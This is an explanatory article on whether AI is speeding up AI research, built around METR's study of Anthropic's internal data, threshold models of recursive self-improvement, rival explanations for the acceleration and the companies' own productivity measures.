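So far, AI companies have kept progress going by adding researchers, chips and data every year. If AI now does a useful share of the research, progress could speed up without those inputs growing any faster. Few people dispute that AI helps AI researchers, but people disagree about how much it helps and whether each improvement brings the next one sooner.

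### When the loop sustains itself

As in the growth model described earlier, the loop speeds up only if AI's help with research outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Suppose each point on the Epoch index makes research u times as productive and the next point d times as hard to gain. If staff, chips and data stay fixed, then

time for the next point = time for the last point × d / u.

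When d is larger than u, each point takes longer than the last and progress dies out. When u is larger, each point takes less time than the last.

Suppose the first point takes a month and each point makes the next 15% harder. If each point also makes research 9% more productive, the company gains about nine points in the first year, six in the second and five in the third. If each point makes research 20% more productive, the company gains 16 points in the first 12 months, 16 more in the next six and 16 more in the three after that. Under this formula, the number of points would become infinite at the end of the second year. In reality, something the formula leaves out, such as the supply of chips, would limit progress first.

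AI speeds up research even in the case where progress fizzles. Without help from AI, the company would have gained about seven points in the first year instead of nine. So evidence that AI makes research faster doesn't show that progress can keep accelerating without more people and chips.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the second case a self-sustaining acceleration. In their model it requires

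r × g × s > 1,

where r is the percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency that comes with each 1% growth in research effort, g is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch index, and s is the number of points a company gains when its algorithms become 2.72 times as efficient. (That number is e, the base of natural logarithms.) They put r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, and s at about 6.5. So g has to exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 15% a point.

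### Where the loop stood in September 2026

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, studies had not convincingly shown that AI saved engineers any time. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% a point. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

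The true figure may have been well below 9%. Cunningham and his colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and it covers only the productivity of people, who are one input to research. If salaries make up a third of research costs and each input is weighted by its share of those costs, making people four times as productive multiplies total research effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. That is about 3% per point, a fifth of what the loop needs to sustain itself. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* likewise concludes that the loop would have to become five to ten times as strong.

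But 15% may be the wrong threshold. Some estimates of algorithmic progress are as high as tenfold a year. If that is right and research inputs only tripled, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which the 9% estimate would exceed. An average over 16 points also doesn't show any change along the way. Cunningham and his colleagues believe that recent gains in capability have helped research more than earlier ones did, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

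Even if the loop passes the threshold, it may not stay above it. Suppose two processes each account for half the computing a model needs, and AI is good at improving only one of them. If AI eliminated the computing needed for that process, the total would halve, and further progress would then depend entirely on the other process. Cunningham and his colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also think the loop could accelerate narrowly, because it only needs AI that is good at improving AI. A company's models might improve rapidly at programming and mathematics while getting better at other work no faster than before.

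A slower feedback loop runs through revenue, as better models bring in money that companies spend on chips. In spring 2026 Todd calculated that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Much of this apparent acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so total growth would speed up even if neither company was growing faster than before.

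### METR's study inside Anthropic

METR has published the best evidence on how much AI speeds up research at a real company. Its staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it free access to their models.

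METR had far more access to Anthropic than outsiders normally get. Its list of what it saw, reproduced by thezvi, includes scores for internal models, records of how efficient pretraining and reinforcement learning had become, figures on training compute and headcount, and spending on AI agents over time. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff and worked closely with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration. Anthropic declined a few of METR's data requests.

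The scores covered three unreleased models. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training what METR calls Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. METR found that Anthropic's scores on its own index, the AECI, rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Luisa Rodriguez, an 80,000 Hours podcast host, reports that METR nearly always got a figure of around two when it repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, other sets of benchmarks and some models left out.

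METR's overall estimate, which draws on all the evidence it saw, is less precise. Most of the staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Those figures would mean that Anthropic now makes in one year the progress that used to take it 16 months or three years, respectively. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that team members disagreed with one another.

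METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, again with a lot of uncertainty. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but, in METR's view, can't explain why it has lasted. The timing also fits, since the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. One researcher told METR that the company had found promising directions because people can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

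The timing is weaker evidence than it seems. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, which is when the line bends. If AI's contribution grew gradually, as METR believes, the scores should have curved upwards over the year, and it is hard to tell a curve from a bend with only a handful of models. The case for the 80% therefore depends mostly on METR's other evidence.

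METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration, and found no sign that Anthropic would run into a serious shortage of training compute, computing for experiments, data or algorithmic improvements within 12 months. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it says it is not confident in its conclusion. The finding is useful evidence against a stall already being visible from inside a leading company, though it is little help in predicting 2028.

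### What readers cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to disclose that they depended on redacted material.

Readers can therefore see that the AECI scores rose faster, but they can't see most of the reasoning that leads from this to the 80% figure. thezvi notes that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge whether METR overlooked a bottleneck.

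The redacted evidence may not be decisive. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which reproduces the opening of METR's report in German, includes a warning that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations. Researchers at METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

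That is a reasonable defence, but it comes from a company that was about to sell shares. Investors may like to hear that progress has doubled, while regulators may not, so it isn't clear whether Anthropic would want the public evidence to overstate or understate the acceleration. METR did show some independence. According to KSL, it compared public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and said the public one understated the acceleration.

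### Other explanations for the faster pace

Anthropic may instead have been catching up. Between Opus 4.5 and Fable 5, its scores on the public Epoch index rose at about 23 points a year, 1.6 times as fast as the field's record score. A company that is behind can learn from its rivals' work, so it may progress faster than they do even if AI does none of its research.

METR accepts that Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models. It suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models may have been less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models. But if Models 2 to 4 kept improving at the faster rate after Anthropic had caught up, something else must have been driving the improvement. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to cast doubt on METR's result using public data and ended up convinced by it.

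OpenAI's results are harder to reconcile with METR's explanation. Its models are about as good as Anthropic's and its researchers use them heavily, yet OpenAI, using a similar measure, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. One possible reason is that OpenAI got a one-time boost from reinforcement learning first, as nostalgebraist's dates suggest. METR's reply is that a breakthrough could not have sped up progress for this long, but that is less convincing here because OpenAI's faster pace appears to have lasted well over a year. Another possible reason is that AI sped up research at OpenAI while the boost from reinforcement learning was fading, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

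A second explanation is faster growth in spending, which Imas and Garicano emphasise. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, mentions similar doubts from David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, including the objection that Anthropic's spending on computing had grown even faster than its capabilities.

Fast growth in spending can explain an acceleration only if that growth has sped up. If computing grew fivefold a year under the old rate of progress, it has to grow faster than that to raise the rate. METR says this did not happen with training compute. But most research computing goes into experiments. Cunningham and his colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs. If Anthropic's split is similar, METR's statement covers a small part of Anthropic's research computing, and METR's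 public findings don't show whether the rest grew faster.

It is also hard to separate AI's own contribution from the effect of spending, because AI research assistants need computing power, which costs companies money. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Any resulting speed-up came from both AI and spending. The share can't simply grow that much again, because two 100-fold increases are possible only if it starts at 0.01% or less.

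Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, which would make a normal pace look like an acceleration. METR lists this as one way it might be wrong. Public data only modestly support this explanation, because Anthropic's old trend of 13.6 points a year was nearly as steep as the whole field's. If the normal pace were 18 points a year and the later rate were 26, progress would still have sped up by a factor of about 1.4.

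Toby Ord reaches the same figure with a different argument. He points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier Claude models, and that such runs usually bring a one-time jump. If one allows for that jump, the rest of Anthropic's scores rise only 1.4 times as fast as before, according to Rodriguez. This doesn't conflict with METR's finding on training compute, because a company can increase its compute at a steady average rate and still make one big increase during the year METR measured.

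Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the main part of the evidence that Anthropic left visible. METR agrees that the hidden evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Readers who trust METR therefore have reason to stay closer to 2, but those who want to rely only on what they can check have good reason to prefer a figure nearer 1.4.

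The last of these explanations is that the AECI favours tasks that a computer or another model can grade, and Anthropic's progress may have sped up much more on those tasks than on others. METR accepts this too, and its main conclusion covers only well-specified tasks. The index can also understate a speed-up. METR points out that AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks have not been rising much faster than before, even though models have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

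### The companies' own measures

Anthropic has published several measures of how much AI contributes to its research. They range from 1.5 to 12, partly because they measure different things.

| What Anthropic measured | Result | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research work that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic's own models made the ratings |
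| Staff's estimates of their own productivity | About 4 times in April, about 12 times in October | Informal answers with no check on results |
| Code merged per day | 8 times the 2021–2024 level | More code may not mean more research |
| Pace of progress, in the Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 times the earlier pace | A lower bound, not a best estimate |

The first row is Anthropic's automation index, which the company described in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development. It measures the share of work that Claude leads under human supervision. The rise since February is striking, but the share of work Claude leads doesn't directly show how much faster research is going. If that 26% used to take 26% of researchers' time and Claude now does it instantly, research goes only 1.35 times as fast. The speedup would be even smaller if Claude took over the easiest tasks first.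 In a comment that thezvi quotes, Todd extrapolated the index and found that Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might come near full automation by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the first 26% was.

Cunningham and his colleagues report that, in an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, while Claude models from 2025 did so 50% of the time. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) gives results from a test of whether models could substitute for the company's researchers. Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos Preview scored 54.8%. Mythos 5, which came out after Mythos Preview, scored only 50.3%, so either the test is noisy or a newer model isn't always a better researcher.

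The staff estimates are the most dramatic and the least reliable. In informal Slack polls, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR called the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought. In May, METR (2026) had similarly criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers more widely, they reported a much larger gain in speed than in the value of their work.

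Even if the 12-fold figure were accurate, Anthropic would still be below the 15% threshold. By June, Fable 5 was about 21 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Four more months at METR's estimated pace would add eight or nine points, for a total of around 30. A 12-fold increase over 30 points again works out to about 9% per point.

Claude wrote more than four fifths of the code Anthropic published in May, according to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, up from a few per cent before Claude Code came out. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how eight times as much code affects research. Writing code is only part of a researcher's job, but if each line is as useful as before, coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output, according to all the models Kwa (2026) examined.

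A simplified calculation shows how much depends on that condition. If code counts for a third of research and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code doubles output (8^(1/3) = 2). If AI needs twice as many lines as a person for the same task, the useful increase in code is only fourfold, and output rises by a factor of about 1.6. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him, and that Claude checked the calculations but no second person did.

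The last row matters most for Anthropic's own rules, which require extra precautions once AI has sped up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. The 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 system card, published in September, is a lower bound, so it neither establishes nor rules out a sustained doubling. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". Rodriguez reports that METR got 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, but no measurement of this kind is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

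Shortly before METR's report came out, Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration, according to Hyperdimensional. In a later filing, Anthropic said it had met the definition, based partly on what it expected from its next models. A company has little reason to say this falsely in a legal document, because doing so commits it to expensive security measures. But the filing contains no new data on how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

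### From faster researchers to faster progress

A 12-fold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company are compatible. If AI made 55% of all research work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, research overall would go about twice as fast. Making that 55% a hundred times as fast would make research overall only 2.2 times as fast.

Much of the remaining time is spent waiting for training runs. Suppose a project takes two weeks of programming and four weeks of training runs. If AI makes the programming 12 times as fast, the project still takes more than four weeks, so it goes only 1.4 times as fast. The researcher can start other projects in the meantime, but those need chips too, so extra ideas help only if researchers get better at choosing which ones to test. Economists have tried to measure how far more research labour can make up for a shortage of computing, but Cunningham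 and his colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

Other work depends on people outside the company. Hindustan Times gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised. AI that writes perfect code would not shorten those negotiations.

Researchers' estimates of their own productivity could also miss part of AI's contribution. If an agent finds an improvement without anyone's help, no researcher will count it. METR heard that such autonomous contributions are still minor at Anthropic but may soon grow. If they do, staff polls will become an even poorer guide to the company's pace.

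### Disclosures that would settle the matter

AI companies already have much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how companies divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The first two would show whether the acceleration came from larger inputs. For example, if Anthropic published the total computing power it used for research in each quarter since 2024, outsiders could see whether that total grew faster after October 2025. To keep the amounts from rivals, a company could publish only the trend, as an index starting at 100.

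They also suggest a cheap survey in which a company asks its research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice as many researchers, with twice as much computing, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone would add almost nothing, computing is the bottleneck, and AI that acts as extra researchers won't add much either. The answers would still be opinions, but managers may be better at judging this than individuals are at judging their own speed.

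An experiment would be more convincing. Anthropic could give similar teams the same computing budget, let half of them use its latest model and restrict the others to one that scores ten points lower, and measure how much each team improves the efficiency of training. To reach the 15% threshold, the latest model would have to make research about four times as productive as the older one. If it made research only about 1.3 times as productive, that would match the weaker estimate of 3% a point and mean that the loop was still far from sustaining itself. The experiment would slow some of the company's teams for several months, which is probably why nobody has reported running one.

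McCandlish said in November that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of its pace. The analysis would be most useful if Anthropic included every internal model's score and the date its training finished, and let an outside group test those models on questions the company had never seen. This would show whether the faster rate holds outside the company's own benchmarks, even if the reasons for it remained secret.
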